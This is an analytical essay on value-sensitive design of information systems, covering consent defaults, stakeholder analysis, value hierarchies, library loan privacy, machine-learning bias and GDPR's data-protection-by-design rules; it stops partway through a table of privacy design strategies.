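# Value-sensitive design of information systems: how far can it steer technology toward privacy, fairness and human rights?

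## What it means to design for values

Value-sensitive design (VSD) is a family of methods for building moral aims, such as privacy and fairness, into information systems during their design. Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington began it in the 1990s. Researchers have since applied it to web browsers, implantable medical devices and systems that serve countries recovering from mass violence. The methods rest on the idea that technical choices, such as default settings, can settle moral questions, sometimes for millions of people at once.

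In September 2012 Apple gave the iPhone an advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognise the same device in different apps. People who did not want companies to follow them had to find an opt-out setting, and few did. On 26 April 2021 Apple reversed the default. An app that tracks people across other companies' apps and websites must now show a prompt with two buttons, "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track". Unless the user allows tracking, the app receives a string of zeros instead of the identifier. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining App Tracking Transparency*, reports an estimate by Kraft and colleagues that the share of US users whom advertisers could track fell from 72.6% to 17.9%, though agreement rates have since recovered somewhat. The main change was in the default for people who had never agreed to tracking, since opinions about privacy are unlikely to have shifted that far.

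Apple uses a separate consent prompt for its own advertising, arguing that this advertising uses only data from Apple's services. Germany's Federal Cartel Office found that Apple's apps got more favourable consent prompts than other developers' apps, according to Reuters' *Apple To Change App Data Consent Rules, German Regulator Says* (2026). The writer Nick Heer, quoted in Tsai's *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (2026), noticed that the button to refuse is at the top of the prompt for other companies' apps but at the bottom of the prompt for Apple's advertising. In August 2026 Apple agreed to remove "possibly discouraging symbols and wording" from the German version. Poland's regulator ordered changes in October, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *UOKiK intervenes in Apple’s App Tracking Transparency policy* (2026).

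Browser makers faced a similar choice over third-party cookies, small files that let advertising companies follow a person from site to site. Safari and Firefox have blocked them since 2020. Google promised that year to phase them out of Chrome but dropped the promise in 2024, a decision that the digital-rights group EFF called "bad for your privacy and good for Google's business". Engineers at all these companies knew how to protect people from tracking, but the firm that owned each product decided whether they did. Safari's blocking may also have served Apple's own advertising.

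### Values and stakeholders

Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, define a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life. Their examples include friendship, clean air, nice manners and morning tea, but value-sensitive design concentrates on moral values, which concern fairness, justice, human welfare and virtue. In information systems the usual ones are privacy, autonomy, informed consent, accountability and freedom from bias. The paper gives each a working definition, such as privacy as a person's claim or right to determine what information about them can reach others. The later *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) includes the moral emphasis in the definition of value itself, which ends "with a focus on ethics and morality".

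Moral values differ from usability, which means how easy to learn, consistent and forgiving of mistakes a system is. The usability researcher Jakob Nielsen imagined a program that looks for fraud among people claiming unemployment benefits by asking them many personal questions and comparing the answers. The program might be very usable, but people might still find it unacceptable because it invades their privacy.

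The definition covers anything people consider important, including things that are wrong. In the Public Sphere Project's description of VSD, values such as justice and human dignity have moral standing whether or not a particular group upholds them. Its example is slavery, which does not become acceptable because a society believes in it and practises it. This is hard to reconcile with the definition, because researchers can find out what people consider important by asking them, but moral standing that doesn't depend on opinion has to be argued for, from moral theory or from human rights. The VSD Lab's page *About VSD* at least separates the values that designers personally hold, the values that a technology explicitly supports, and the values of its stakeholders, so that a project team cannot easily pass off its own preferences as everyone's.

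A system has direct stakeholders, the people and organisations that use it or its output, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it but do not use it. Friedman and colleagues illustrate the difference with computerised medical records. Insurance companies, hospitals, doctors and nurses use the records, so they are direct stakeholders, and designers have often considered them. Patients, whom the records describe, are indirect stakeholders. They have the most to lose if the wrong person reads a record, but designers have paid too little attention to their privacy.

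The same person can be both a direct and an indirect stakeholder. A city planner who runs a traffic simulation is a direct stakeholder at work and an indirect one at home, if the simulation helps decide where a road will go. Direct stakeholders may also lack power, as when an assembly-line worker uses a system all day but has no say in it. The indirect class has no obvious boundary. Friedman and colleagues admit that for some designs it could include everyone, and they advise giving priority to people whom the system affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. This advice is sensible, but the designer must still judge who those people are.

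### Three views of technology and values

Many people, including many who build technology, hold that tools are neutral. A knife can kill someone or peel an orange for a hungry person, and on this view the praise or blame belongs to whoever holds it. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, considers the philosopher Joseph Pitt the most thorough defender of this view. Pitt argues that if artefacts contained values in any interesting sense, we should be able to find them by examining the artefacts, and that we cannot.

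Pitt challenges a famous story about road bridges on Long Island, New York. The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote in 1980 that the planner Robert Moses deliberately built the bridges too low for buses, to keep Black people who depended on public transport away from the beaches. Pitt points out that the blueprint gives both the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed as numbers, and he sees no principled way to call one a moral value and the other plain engineering.

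Miller replies that Pitt has confused whether a value is present with whether anyone can see it. If Winner's story is true, the low bridges worked because people did not notice them, whereas an open ban would probably have met opposition. Miller also thinks that we can often identify values in an artefact. He looks for a morally loaded function, physical features that the artefact needs to perform it well, and the absence of any other reasonable justification for those features. One of his examples is city benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. Miller's test gives critics and designers something definite to argue about, but it still requires judgement. A city council might answer that the bars help older people to stand up, and they would then have to decide whether that justification is reasonable.

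The bridges themselves are weak evidence. Historians have disputed Winner's account, and Miller treats it as true only for the sake of argument.

Miller does not need the stronger claim that designers fix values in an artefact and users can do little about it. Sea dikes, an example Miller takes from the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, fit that claim about as well as anything does. A dike's function is to protect people from flooding, which is hard to describe without mentioning safety. A knife is different because its function, cutting, can be described without mentioning the good or harm that results.

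Value-sensitive design (VSD) takes what Friedman and colleagues call an interactional view of technology. A technology's features make some values easier to support and others harder, but the result also depends on what users are trying to do. A screwdriver is good for turning screws and can also pry things open or dig up weeds, but it is useless as a pillow. An online calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail makes it easy to hold staff to account and difficult for them to keep anything private. Staff might respond with vague entries, but they then have to do the work of protecting their own privacy. Companies also redesign their products in response to users' reactions, most familiarly through ordinary software updates.

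The interactional view fits the iPhone figures better than the two alternatives. Apple's design never fixed the outcome, since people could refuse tracking before 2021 and can permit it now. If the design were neutral, changing the default should have made little difference, but the trackable share fell by about three-quarters.

### Intended, embodied and realised values

People don't always use a system as its designers planned, so the claim that it "respects privacy" may mean several things. Intended values are those the designers aim for. Embodied values are those the system's properties support when people use it as they should. Realised values are those that result in practice.

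Suppose a team building a web browser wants people to give informed consent before a site stores a cookie. For every cookie, the team adds a prompt that names the site and lets the user accept or decline. The intended value is informed consent, but the browser embodies less than that, because it lets people refuse without telling them what harm or benefit might follow. Even the chance to refuse may mean little in use. Friedman and colleagues, who worked on a browser of their own, concluded that people who face too many such requests become numb to them and accept or decline by rote. When that happens, the browser realises neither information nor consent, even if a log of clicks shows that every user agreed.

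Friedman and her co-workers reviewed Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer from 1995 to 1999 and found that users had gained more options and could see more of what cookies were doing. But neither browser explained the potential harms and benefits of a particular cookie, and Internet Explorer users had to decline third-party cookies one at a time. Both browsers still accepted all cookies by default, as they had in 1995.

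The three terms also help in deciding what to fix. If the system does not embody what its designers intended, they have to change the design. If the design is sound but people use it in ways the designers did not intend, training or workplace rules may be enough. If unforeseen harm appears, the designers may have left a value out of their aims.

Philosophers disagree about whether a value must be intended in order to be embodied. Some hold that embodied values depend on both an artefact's functions and its designers' intentions. Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, objects that this makes the values hard to know and leaves no room for them to change. Klenk proposes looking instead at affordances, the actions that an artefact makes more likely in given circumstances. If video recommendation software keeps leading people to falsehoods, for example, affordances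 allow us to attribute the harm to its design even if its makers never planned it. Relying on intentions makes that hard to do. Ignoring intentions also has a drawback, because a bread knife makes stabbing easier and few people would say that it embodies killing. Klenk's approach still seems more practical for an outsider who has to assess a system without knowing what its designers intended.

### From Wiener to the 1990s

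These concerns are nearly as old as electronic computing. In the 1950s Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), argued that technology could help make people better and society more just, but only if people took control of it and stopped worshipping their own gadgets. Two decades later the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum complained that people had come to think so technically that they no longer asked whether they needed a device, only how to make it safe or whether it would work.

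Several research fields addressed parts of the problem. Computer ethics analysed values such as privacy in the context of computing, and social informatics studied systems already in use. Researchers in computer-supported cooperative work built tools for people working together. Participatory design, which had explicitly democratic aims, developed ways to even out power between groups with unequal influence over a system.

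Friedman's work in the 1990s drew on all of these. In 1996 she and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published a study of bias in computer systems, and VSD took shape around the same time. It was broader than its predecessors, extending beyond the workplace to homes, schools, commerce and public life, and beyond cooperation and participation to every value of moral importance. Designers who follow it are also meant to begin early and to combine three kinds of investigation: conceptual (analysing the values), empirical (studying the people) and technical (examining or building the technology). Related approaches developed alongside it, including Design for Values at Delft in the Netherlands, in which designers turn values step by step into design requirements. In October 2017, Friedman and colleagues found more than 3,500 works mentioning value-sensitive design, with over 400 new ones in each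 of the two previous years. These counts reflect academic interest but are weak evidence of what companies built.

### Three positions

Friedman and her co-authors acknowledged that value-sensitive design has limits, since moral values may conflict with economic goals and with power. They argued that a detailed alternative design would still help citizens and advocacy groups respond to anyone who called a harmful proposal the only reasonable choice. Opinions differ on how useful this is.

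Advocates of value-sensitive design and Design for Values hold that designers can systematically build values into technology if they start early and consider everyone the system affects. Others object that this leaves the choice of values too open. They want designers to take values from human rights, with law and technical standards to enforce those values. More sceptical critics think neither design methods nor law steers technology very much as long as owners, platforms and budgets determine what designers build.

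## The case that designers can build values in

Advocates of value-sensitive design argue that designers cannot leave values out of their work, whether they handle them deliberately or by accident. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, points out that every design rests at least implicitly on value judgements, even if these are only practical or financial. A team that never discusses privacy, for example, still decides how much its system records.

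According to Friedman and colleagues, the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven has listed four claims that value-sensitive design shares with related approaches: technology can express and embed values; it has real effects, some far from obvious, on people who use it and people who do not; it matters morally that designers think about these values explicitly; and they should start early. The last claim is the most practical, because a team that discovers a privacy problem after release may have to rebuild a database that other software already depends on.

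Friedman and her co-authors want moral values to have the same standing as reliability, efficiency and correctness. A designer who ignored reliability would be negligent, even though nobody expects a system never to fail. Their motto is "progress, not perfection". This makes their position easier to defend, since a single failure does not refute it, but it also makes success harder to measure.

### Three investigations and a web browser

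Value-sensitive design combines conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. In conceptual work, designers identify the stakeholders and define the values at stake. How they define a value can change what they need to do. Friedman and colleagues, for example, hold that people trust others who could harm them when they believe those others will not. The Computer Science and Telecommunications Board, a US advisory body, applied the word "trust" to systems that perform as expected, for instance by staying secure and reliable. A team that adopts the board's definition will test its servers, while one that adopts the first definition must also find out whether users have reason to believe in the company's goodwill.

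Empirical investigations study people, using any method from the social sciences. Researchers might interview users, measure their heart rates, or compare what they say about privacy with what they do. Technical investigations study the technology itself, either by examining how an existing system helps or hinders a value or by building a new system. For example, a video link between offices that blurs the picture gives workers more privacy than a clear one, but shows their colleagues less about who is present and what they are doing.

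Designers are meant to go back and forth among these investigations, as the team on an early web browser project did. In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that 59% of websites that collected identifying information neither told users about it nor asked for their consent. In a Harris poll the same year, 88% of users wanted sites to ask. Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and their colleagues set out to build a browser that would support informed consent to cookies.

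They began by defining informed consent, drawing on sources such as the Belmont Report, a set of US guidelines from 1978 for protecting people who take part in research. They arrived at five criteria. Being informed requires disclosure, meaning accurate information about the harms and benefits to expect, and comprehension, meaning a correct understanding of that information. Consent requires voluntariness, meaning that nobody controls or coerces the decision; competence, meaning the mental, emotional and physical capabilities to make it; and agreement, meaning a reasonably clear opportunity to accept or decline, and to withdraw later.

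The team then used these criteria to audit Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer from 1995 to 1999. Millett, Friedman and Felten found in *Cookies and web browser design* that consent had improved but six problems remained. For example, the browsers still accepted every cookie by default. They could alert users when a site wanted to store a cookie, but not when it wanted to use one or for what purpose. Using the five criteria, the auditors could specify that extra menus had given experienced users more opportunity to agree or refuse, but that disclosure was still poor and novices had not agreed to anything.

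The team then set out to build something better by adding three mechanisms to Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape's browser. The first was a sidebar that made users aware of cookies without interrupting them. Whenever a site set a cookie, an entry appeared in the sidebar, red for a third-party cookie and green for any other. Clicking on an entry gave users the other two mechanisms, which were information about that cookie and cookies in general, and controls for managing that cookie on the spot.

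Early versions supported consent but made the browser harder to use. After tests with users, the team added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, which requires the browser to meet the other five without unduly diverting people from what they are doing. Otherwise people click by rote, a problem now familiar from cookie banners. The team would probably not have derived this criterion from the Belmont Report, because a medical researcher asks for consent once, while a browser could ask many times in an hour. The user tests changed the team's idea of informed consent as well as the software.

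Researchers on other projects applied the model to the machine-generated advertisements in Gmail and to a privacy licence for software that tracks a phone's location.

The Mozilla work showed that engineers could improve consent in mainstream software without making it unusable. But the team released the new features as a plug-in, which helped only people who installed it. It did not help novices whose browsers accepted every cookie by default, a setting the audit had identified as one of the main faults.

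While the cookie project concentrated on users, the Room with a View project also studied people who were not users. Peter Kahn, Friedman and their colleagues put large screens in offices showing a live view of a nearby plaza with a fountain. They expected the view to benefit workers without windows. In preliminary results from a laboratory experiment, people looked at the screen as often as others looked through a real window, but when people looked for 30 seconds or more, the real window did more to help them recover from mild stress.

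The camera also filmed everyone who crossed the plaza. The researchers surveyed 750 of these passers-by and interviewed another 30 in depth. More women than men were concerned about their privacy, regardless of whether the pictures went to a local office or to Tokyo, or whether one person or millions would see them. Surveying only the office workers would have missed these concerns, and averaging the answers of all passers-by would have hidden the difference between women and men. Designers therefore need to know which groups object as well as how many people do.

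### Values that a system supports and values that people dispute

Paul Waddell, Alan Borning and their colleagues developed UrbanSim, a computer simulation of how cities grow, so that planners could compare policies, such as a new railway line or a limit on urban growth, over twenty years or more. Unlike the browser team, whose aim was informed consent, they had no single clear aim to start from, because planners and residents disagree about what a city is for. Some want walkable neighbourhoods or open space, while others want room for business, cheaper housing, shorter commutes or less government.

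The team responded by separating two kinds of value. It committed itself to fairness, accountability and democracy, which it called explicitly supported values. Stakeholder values were those that residents and officials disagreed about, and because of the team's commitment to democracy, the simulation was not supposed to favour any of them or rule them out in advance. Users could choose from a large collection of indicators, such as the amount of rural land that would become urban each year, the degree to which poor people would live apart from others, or the share of journeys by car and by public transport. An advocate of business and an advocate of open space could run the same scenario and judge it by different indicators.

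These commitments shaped how the software represented space. To simulate walking, UrbanSim needed a finer spatial grid than cars alone would have required, because many walks are short enough to begin and end inside one large square. The finer grid made the simulation more demanding, and a team interested only in road traffic would have had no reason to use it. But a coarse grid would have biased the software towards drivers, even if nobody intended it, because planners could not have asked what a policy would do for pedestrians. The team justified the finer grid by fairness between kinds of transport and by democracy, since many residents cared about walking.

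This is the best evidence in these early projects that a moral aim can affect a system's internal structure as well as its buttons and menus. The programmers also stored results in a database separate from the simulation's models, so that they could quickly add an indicator when somebody raised a new concern.

The designers also had their own values, which leaned towards protecting the environment. Friedman and colleagues describe how the team held periodic design reviews to check that UrbanSim treated economic development just as fairly. The reviews were a sensible precaution, though they depended on the team recognising its own slant.

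For accountability, the team published the code, its plans and a list of known faults. A real traffic light in the laboratory turned red when a new version of the software failed a test. The team also checked the simulation by starting it with 1980 data for Eugene and Springfield in Oregon and running it forward to 1994. The predicted and actual distributions of jobs had a correlation of 0.917, allowing for errors of one 150-metre square. Part of that agreement probably came from the 1980 data rather than the simulation, because many workplaces stay where they are for 14 years.

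Friedman and colleagues do not think that UrbanSim makes planning democratic. It can give every side figures to argue with, but a council can ignore them. People can also dispute the values it supports. A resident who wants as little government as possible might object to planning a region by simulation at all, however fairly the software treats buses and cars.

### Thirteen values and fourteen methods

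Teams that are new to this work may not know which values to look for. Friedman and her co-authors list thirteen that system design often affects.

| Value | Working definition |
|---|---|
| Human welfare | Physical, material and psychological well-being |
| Ownership and property | A right to possess, use, manage, profit from and bequeath an object or information |
| Privacy | A claim or right to determine what information about oneself can reach others |
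| Freedom from bias | Absence of systematic unfairness to individuals or groups |
| Universal usability | Making everyone a successful user of information technology |
| Trust | Expectations between people who can show goodwill, feel vulnerable and experience betrayal |
| Autonomy | The ability to decide, plan and act in pursuit of one's goals |
| Informed consent | Agreement that meets the five criteria of the cookie project |
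| Accountability | The ability to trace actions to a particular person or institution |
| Courtesy | Politeness and consideration |
| Identity | People's understanding of who they are over time |
| Calmness | A peaceful and composed state of mind |
| Environmental sustainability | Meeting present needs without compromising future generations |

The first nine values come largely from moral theories about duties and consequences, and the other four are there because they often matter in system design. The list is a prompt rather than a complete inventory, and its entries overlap. Informed consent, for example, is partly a way of protecting privacy and autonomy. The list can help a designer raise moral questions in a company that isn't used to them, but it can also lead a team to treat the thirteen values as the only ones that count.

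Some researchers would rather ask stakeholders which values matter than use a list. In *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) argue that a list may omit a value that matters in a particular case, but that stakeholders may also fail to mention one, or the team may never find the right stakeholders. Using both seems safer, because a list and a set of interviews are unlikely to have the same gaps.

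Friedman and colleagues surveyed 14 methods for this work, and Van de Poel cites 17 from a 2019 book by Friedman and Hendry. Several help designers find out whom a technology affects and what those people care about. Stakeholder analysis led one team to consider bus drivers, who would not use a phone app for passengers but whose work it would affect. Value scenarios are short stories about what might happen if a technology became widespread and stayed in use for years. Researchers also ask people to draw. Asked to sketch a secure connection, one web user drew encrypted information crossing the internet and another drew a box around a safe place, which suggests that the same padlock symbol could mislead them in different ways.

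Interviewers rely heavily on the question "Why?" An older person might dislike a video system that lets relatives check on them at home. Asked why, they may say they are happy for the family to know that they have visitors, but not who the visitors are. Designers could then consider a different system, such as one that reports a visit without showing a face. In a related method, interviewers vary the scale of a question, for instance by asking whether people mind if strangers can search public records by city, by home address or by full name.

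Rough models can make an unfamiliar choice concrete. Researchers who wanted to protect pacemakers and other heart implants from hackers had to make sure doctors could still access the devices in an emergency. They showed patients several ways to carry a password, including a bracelet, a tattooed barcode and a tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light. The researchers eliminated the ideas that patients found objectionable, which security tests alone would not have identified.

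Other methods help teams analyse what they have heard or resolve conflicts between values. Designers can also change the rules around a system, not just the software. At a large software company, a team building a shared store of knowledge let employees post anonymously. It also worked out how managers should treat contributions in annual performance reviews, since employees might otherwise have feared for their reputations.

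According to the survey, no checklist is enough, and an expert will use a method differently from a novice. This is surely true of most professional work, but it weakens the claim that designers can build values in by following a method, because two teams using the same 14 methods may produce quite different systems.

### From a value to a requirement

Programmers cannot implement "privacy" or "freedom" directly. Van de Poel's value hierarchy, a tool from Delft's Design for Values approach, first breaks a value down into norms, which are what the value requires in a given setting. It then breaks the norms down into design requirements that engineers can build and check. Designers can also start from the requirements and ask what each one is for.

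The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) recounts how Van de Poel illustrated this with housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, one norm is that each hen should have enough living space, and the requirements include at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area. Anyone can check these by measuring the cage. A member of the audience asked whether people who care about animal welfare should be designing battery cages at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question was morally important but said that the approach did not cover it, so designers can use a hierarchy to improve a product that should not be made.

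A library's loan system is a good example from information technology. It stores personal data about users and records what they borrow, as the American Library Association (ALA) explains in its *Library Privacy Guidelines for Library Management Systems*. ALA's *Library Privacy Guidelines for Library Websites, OPACs, and Discovery Services* connect privacy with intellectual freedom, because free inquiry depends on being able to read without scrutiny from the government or anyone else. The library should therefore keep no lasting record of what a person has read. ALA's *Privacy* supports this norm with guidance to keep usage data only as long as necessary and to anonymize it when possible.

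To turn the norm into a requirement, the designer has to know how lending works. Computers in Libraries' *Perspectives on patron privacy and security* (2015) describes the link between a borrower's record and an item's record as the central issue. The library needs this link during a loan to send reminders, renew the item and charge for late return, but mostly does not need it after the item comes back.

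| Level | In the loan system | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Intellectual freedom | People may avoid some books if they think that somebody is watching |
| Norm | The library keeps no lasting record of what a person has read | Nobody can steal or demand a record that does not exist |
| Requirement | The software deletes the link between borrower and item when the item comes back | The library needs the link to manage the loan, but seldom afterwards |
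| Requirement | Statistics on past loans contain no names or other identifying details | The library can still learn which books people use |

A tester can borrow a book, return it and search the database for the link between borrower and book. If it is still there, the system has failed, regardless of the library's privacy policy. The requirement for anonymous statistics is also practical. American Libraries' *A Model for Privacy?* (2022) suggests replacing a borrower's identity with placeholders that keep only general characteristics. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's libraries have anonymized their loan histories, and the university cites the freedom to read as one reason.

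A library could meet both requirements and still fall short of the norm. Some libraries keep the name of an item's last borrower until somebody else takes it out, in case of damage or a dispute about its return. For an unpopular book, that could be years. Computers in Libraries also found in 2015 that most major library catalogues sent ordinary searches over the internet without encryption, so an eavesdropper could see what people were looking for even if the loan system deleted everything on time. The designer would have to add a requirement to encrypt the whole session. The hierarchy lets people inspect each step, but it does not guarantee that anyone has thought of every requirement.

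Much also depends on how the designer understands the value. Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions of privacy and applies them to a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a time. If it means control, users need a way to decide who sees their data and to change their minds later. If it means contextual integrity, information should go only where people would find it fitting, for example to a doctor but not to an employer, so the app would need built-in rules about where data may flow.

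The loan hierarchy above treats privacy as secrecy, but the University of Michigan's library has tried both secrecy and control. Until early 2016, it deleted the link between borrower and book when the book was returned. That year it began keeping everyone's loan history, after a process led by a dean who wanted the library to take a larger part in the university's analysis of student data. Borrowers could look up their own records but could not opt out, and many did not know the records existed. A new computer system gave them a choice in 2021. *Help or Hazard?*, a study of the change, reports that 2,045 people had made an explicit choice by November 2022, and 92.9% of them chose to have a history.

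The figure shows that deleting records on return would frustrate many people who find a history useful. It leaves out everyone who never made a choice, so it doesn't show that nine in ten borrowers want one. In a follow-up survey, 95% of students wanted a history but only 76% of librarians, archivists and curators did, perhaps because library staff know more about what can happen to such records. Borrowers who opt in gain control over their data, but they lose the protection of having no record for a court to demand.

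The Delft blog post proposes adding a fourth level to the hierarchy, between value and norm, where designers would state which conception of the value they have chosen. Michigan's experience supports the idea, since the argument there was more about what respect for readers required than about how to program the system. Van de Poel also suggests drawing up a separate hierarchy for each group of stakeholders to see where they differ. When people share a value and disagree only about a requirement, a new design may satisfy both sides. The Oosterschelde storm barrier in the Netherlands is an example. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* describes it as closing only in severe weather so that the estuary behind it stays salty.

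### What a prototype can test

Once designers have requirements, they can build a prototype and test whether it embodies the values they intended. Van de Poel recommends using it as planned, then in unplanned ways, and looking for consequences that affect other values. Tests of this kind led the cookie team to adopt minimal distraction as a criterion. They are good at exposing a design that doesn't embody the values its designers intended.

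They are much less informative about what will happen when millions of people use a system for years. Efficient light bulbs save energy in the laboratory, but people responded to them by installing more lamps in more places, which cancelled out some of the expected benefit. When the Delft Design for Values Institute's audience raised this case, van de Poel accepted that designers often have to look beyond the product itself. Another question, about systems that include people as well as technology, led to the point that one has to look at the whole system to judge whether a value has been realised. The hierarchy instead breaks values down into requirements for single components.

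People may also discover a concern only when they encounter the product. Google Glass, spectacles with a camera, made people nearby feel their privacy was threatened even when it was not recording. A designer who understood privacy as control over information could have tested the recording functions thoroughly and still missed this concern.

The Mozilla and UrbanSim projects show that skilled teams can turn moral aims into working software. They are weaker evidence for value-sensitive design itself, because neither project had a comparison team that built the same system without the method. UrbanSim's programmers might have chosen a fine grid anyway if a city had asked for better figures on walking. A prototype also can't show that a company will adopt the design, because adoption depends on costs and interests that a research team seldom has to face.

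### Systems that go on learning

Machine learning makes it even harder to rely on tests before release. Umbrello and van de Poel imagine a tax office that uses a neural network to pick out returns for closer inspection. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of many internal connections. The office wants the system to be free from bias, so the designers remove ethnicity from the data, along with postcodes, which can reveal it.

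In a conventional program that might be nearly enough. A network, however, can learn bias from unrepresentative examples or from the past decisions of prejudiced officials. Even if the designers deal with these problems, a system that keeps learning from the results of its inspections may come to behave as if it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote. Examining the network may not reveal the rule. Umbrello and van de Poel say that such a system can "disembody" the values its designers put into it. A learning system can change without anyone deciding that it should, whereas a library system that deletes loan records will keep doing so unless someone changes the program.

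They propose three changes to value-sensitive design. The first is to fill the middle level of the value hierarchy with norms made for AI. They take seven from earlier work on AI for social good, including testing in small steps, preventing people from gaming the system's predictions, giving explanations that suit the recipient, and removing irrelevant data that could lead to unfairness. These norms connect broad values, such as preventing harm, to requirements for a particular system. Some may rule out a technique, for instance if nobody could explain its results.

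Their second change is to distinguish values that a design promotes from values that it must respect. They take the promoted values from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which include good health and strong institutions, and say designers should serve these as far as they can. Respected values, such as fairness and human autonomy, set limits that no design may cross. The distinction is meant to stop a company from excusing an unfair system by pointing to its good cause. It fits awkwardly with their suggestion that the tax software could optimise for both fairness and fraud detection, because an optimiser may trade some fairness for more detected fraud. The office would need to set a minimum level of fairness first.

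The third change is to continue the whole process for as long as the system is in use. Designers would monitor the system's effects and redesign it when it drifted from the values it was meant to support or caused unforeseen harm. For the tax office, this would mean checking regularly whose returns the software selected, even if it had passed every test before release.

Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate their proposal with Corona Datenspende, an app that Germany's public health institute introduced in April 2020. Volunteers shared their postcodes and smartwatch data, such as heart rate and sleep, to help the institute track the spread of Covid-19. Designers can protect privacy in such apps by technical means, such as replacing names with codes and deleting data automatically. It is harder to anticipate how people will behave. Employers might make an app compulsory in practice, and users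 of contact-tracing apps might switch off their phones to hide a meeting, or feel safe and take fewer precautions.

Because of the emergency, the institute released the app directly to the public. Umbrello and van de Poel think this may have been unwise and recommend trials of increasing size, as with new drugs. They applied their method to the app only after its release, so the case illustrates their proposal but does not test it. The proposal also requires someone to pay for years of monitoring and to have the authority to change or withdraw the system. Designers cannot supply all of this themselves, and by then they may have no access to the system or say in how it runs.

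## The case for rights, law and standards

Some people would rather start from human rights, which most governments have already promised to protect, than gather stakeholders' values anew for each project. Binding rights could help with two problems that design methods leave open: stakeholders may hold prejudices as well as principles, and a design team may lack the power to act on a good answer. A company can ignore what its designers learn from interviews, but it risks a fine if it breaks the law.

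### From a right to a requirement

In *Designing for human rights in AI*, Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020) argued that engineers were writing technical fixes for biased software without studying the people it affected, while advocates of ethical AI called for fairness and transparency without explaining how to build them into software. Their proposal keeps the value hierarchy from Design for Values but puts human rights from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights at the top. The Charter's main headings include dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity. Solidarity covers matters such as fair working conditions and social security.

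Stakeholders still have to help work out what a right requires of a particular system. Suppose a company wants software to screen job applications. Equality implies that the software must not disadvantage people with disabilities, for instance by marking them down for an employment gap caused by illness. The design team would ask applicants, recruiters and disability groups how such harm arises and how to prevent it. Dignity might imply that rejected applicants can ask a person for reasons and challenge them. Recruiters might object because appeals take time. Their objection could change how appeals work, but they could not outvote the applicants.

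A right at the top of the hierarchy can also rule out a product, which van de Poel's example of hen cages left aside. Rights are less helpful for settling details. Two teams that both start from equality might disagree about whether the software should recommend the same share of applicants from each group or have the same error rate for each, and it often cannot do both. People also dispute whether human rights are universal, but a company that operates in the EU must obey the laws that protect them regardless.

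### Privacy by design becomes law

Privacy has moved further from principle into engineering than any other right. Ann Cavoukian, then the privacy commissioner of Ontario, Canada, developed privacy by design in the 1990s and later condensed it into seven principles. Under these principles, organisations should prevent privacy problems instead of repairing them, make privacy the default, embed it in the design, keep the system fully functional, protect data from collection to deletion, let outsiders verify what they do, and put users' interests first. Data protection commissioners from around the world endorsed the idea in Jerusalem in 2010.

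The principle of full functionality is the boldest of these, since it implies that privacy need not come at the expense of anything else. Gürses, Troncoso and Diaz (2011), in *Engineering Privacy by Design*, complained that the principles gave engineers little idea of what to do, and proposed starting with data minimisation. One of their examples was a road toll based on how far and where people drive. In the obvious design, a box in each car sends its location to the toll company, which calculates the bill and so has a record of everyone's journeys. In the alternative, the box calculates the bill and sends only the total.

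Drivers might then cheat, so the box also sends cryptographic commitments, which hide their contents from the company but prevent the driver from changing them later. If a roadside camera photographs the car, the company can ask the driver to reveal the contents for that place and time, and it learns nothing about other journeys. The company gets its money and drivers keep their privacy, as Cavoukian hoped. But the private design takes more skill to build, and it would not suit a company that wanted to sell journey data.

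The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, made "data protection by design and by default" compulsory in May 2018. Under Article 25, an organisation must take suitable technical and organisational measures both when it decides how to process personal data and while it does so. One such measure is pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes and storing the key separately). By default, the organisation may process only the data it needs for each purpose. This limits how much data it collects, how it uses them, how long it keeps them and who can see them. For example, a social network must not make a new user's profile public unless the user chooses to.

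Regulators can fine an organisation that breaches Article 25 up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2022 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €265 million under this article. Outsiders had used Facebook's tools for finding friends by phone number to match numbers with accounts in bulk, and data on about 533 million people later appeared online. The tools were working as designed and nobody had broken into a database, so the regulator was punishing a design decision, which a law concerned only with security breaches might not have covered.

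However, Article 25 has a significant gap because it binds the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, but not the company that wrote the software. A clinic that buys a badly designed patient database is responsible for it, while the GDPR only encourages the database's maker to consider data protection. The law therefore affects many designers only if their customers demand better products.

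Article 25 is also vaguely worded. An organisation may take into account the state of the art, the cost, and the risks to people, but the article doesn't specify how to weigh them. Koops and Leenes (2014), in *Privacy regulation cannot be hardcoded*, argue that engineers cannot translate data protection law into rules for a computer, because so much of it depends on context. They would rather use privacy by design to encourage the right attitude in the people who build and run systems. This is a fair objection to hopes of automatic compliance, but it is less of a problem for Article 25 itself. A law that named particular techniques in 2016 would now be out of date, and companies can gradually learn what the wording requires from decisions such as the one about Facebook.

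### Eight strategies for engineers

Engineers still need something more specific than "appropriate measures". In *Privacy Design Strategies* (2014), the computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman derived eight strategies from data protection law and an international privacy standard. A team can consider these general approaches before choosing any particular technology.

| Strategy | What the designer does | Technical example |
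|---|---|---|
| Minimise | Processes as little personal data as possible | An online shop checks that a buyer is over 18 without receiving a date of birth |
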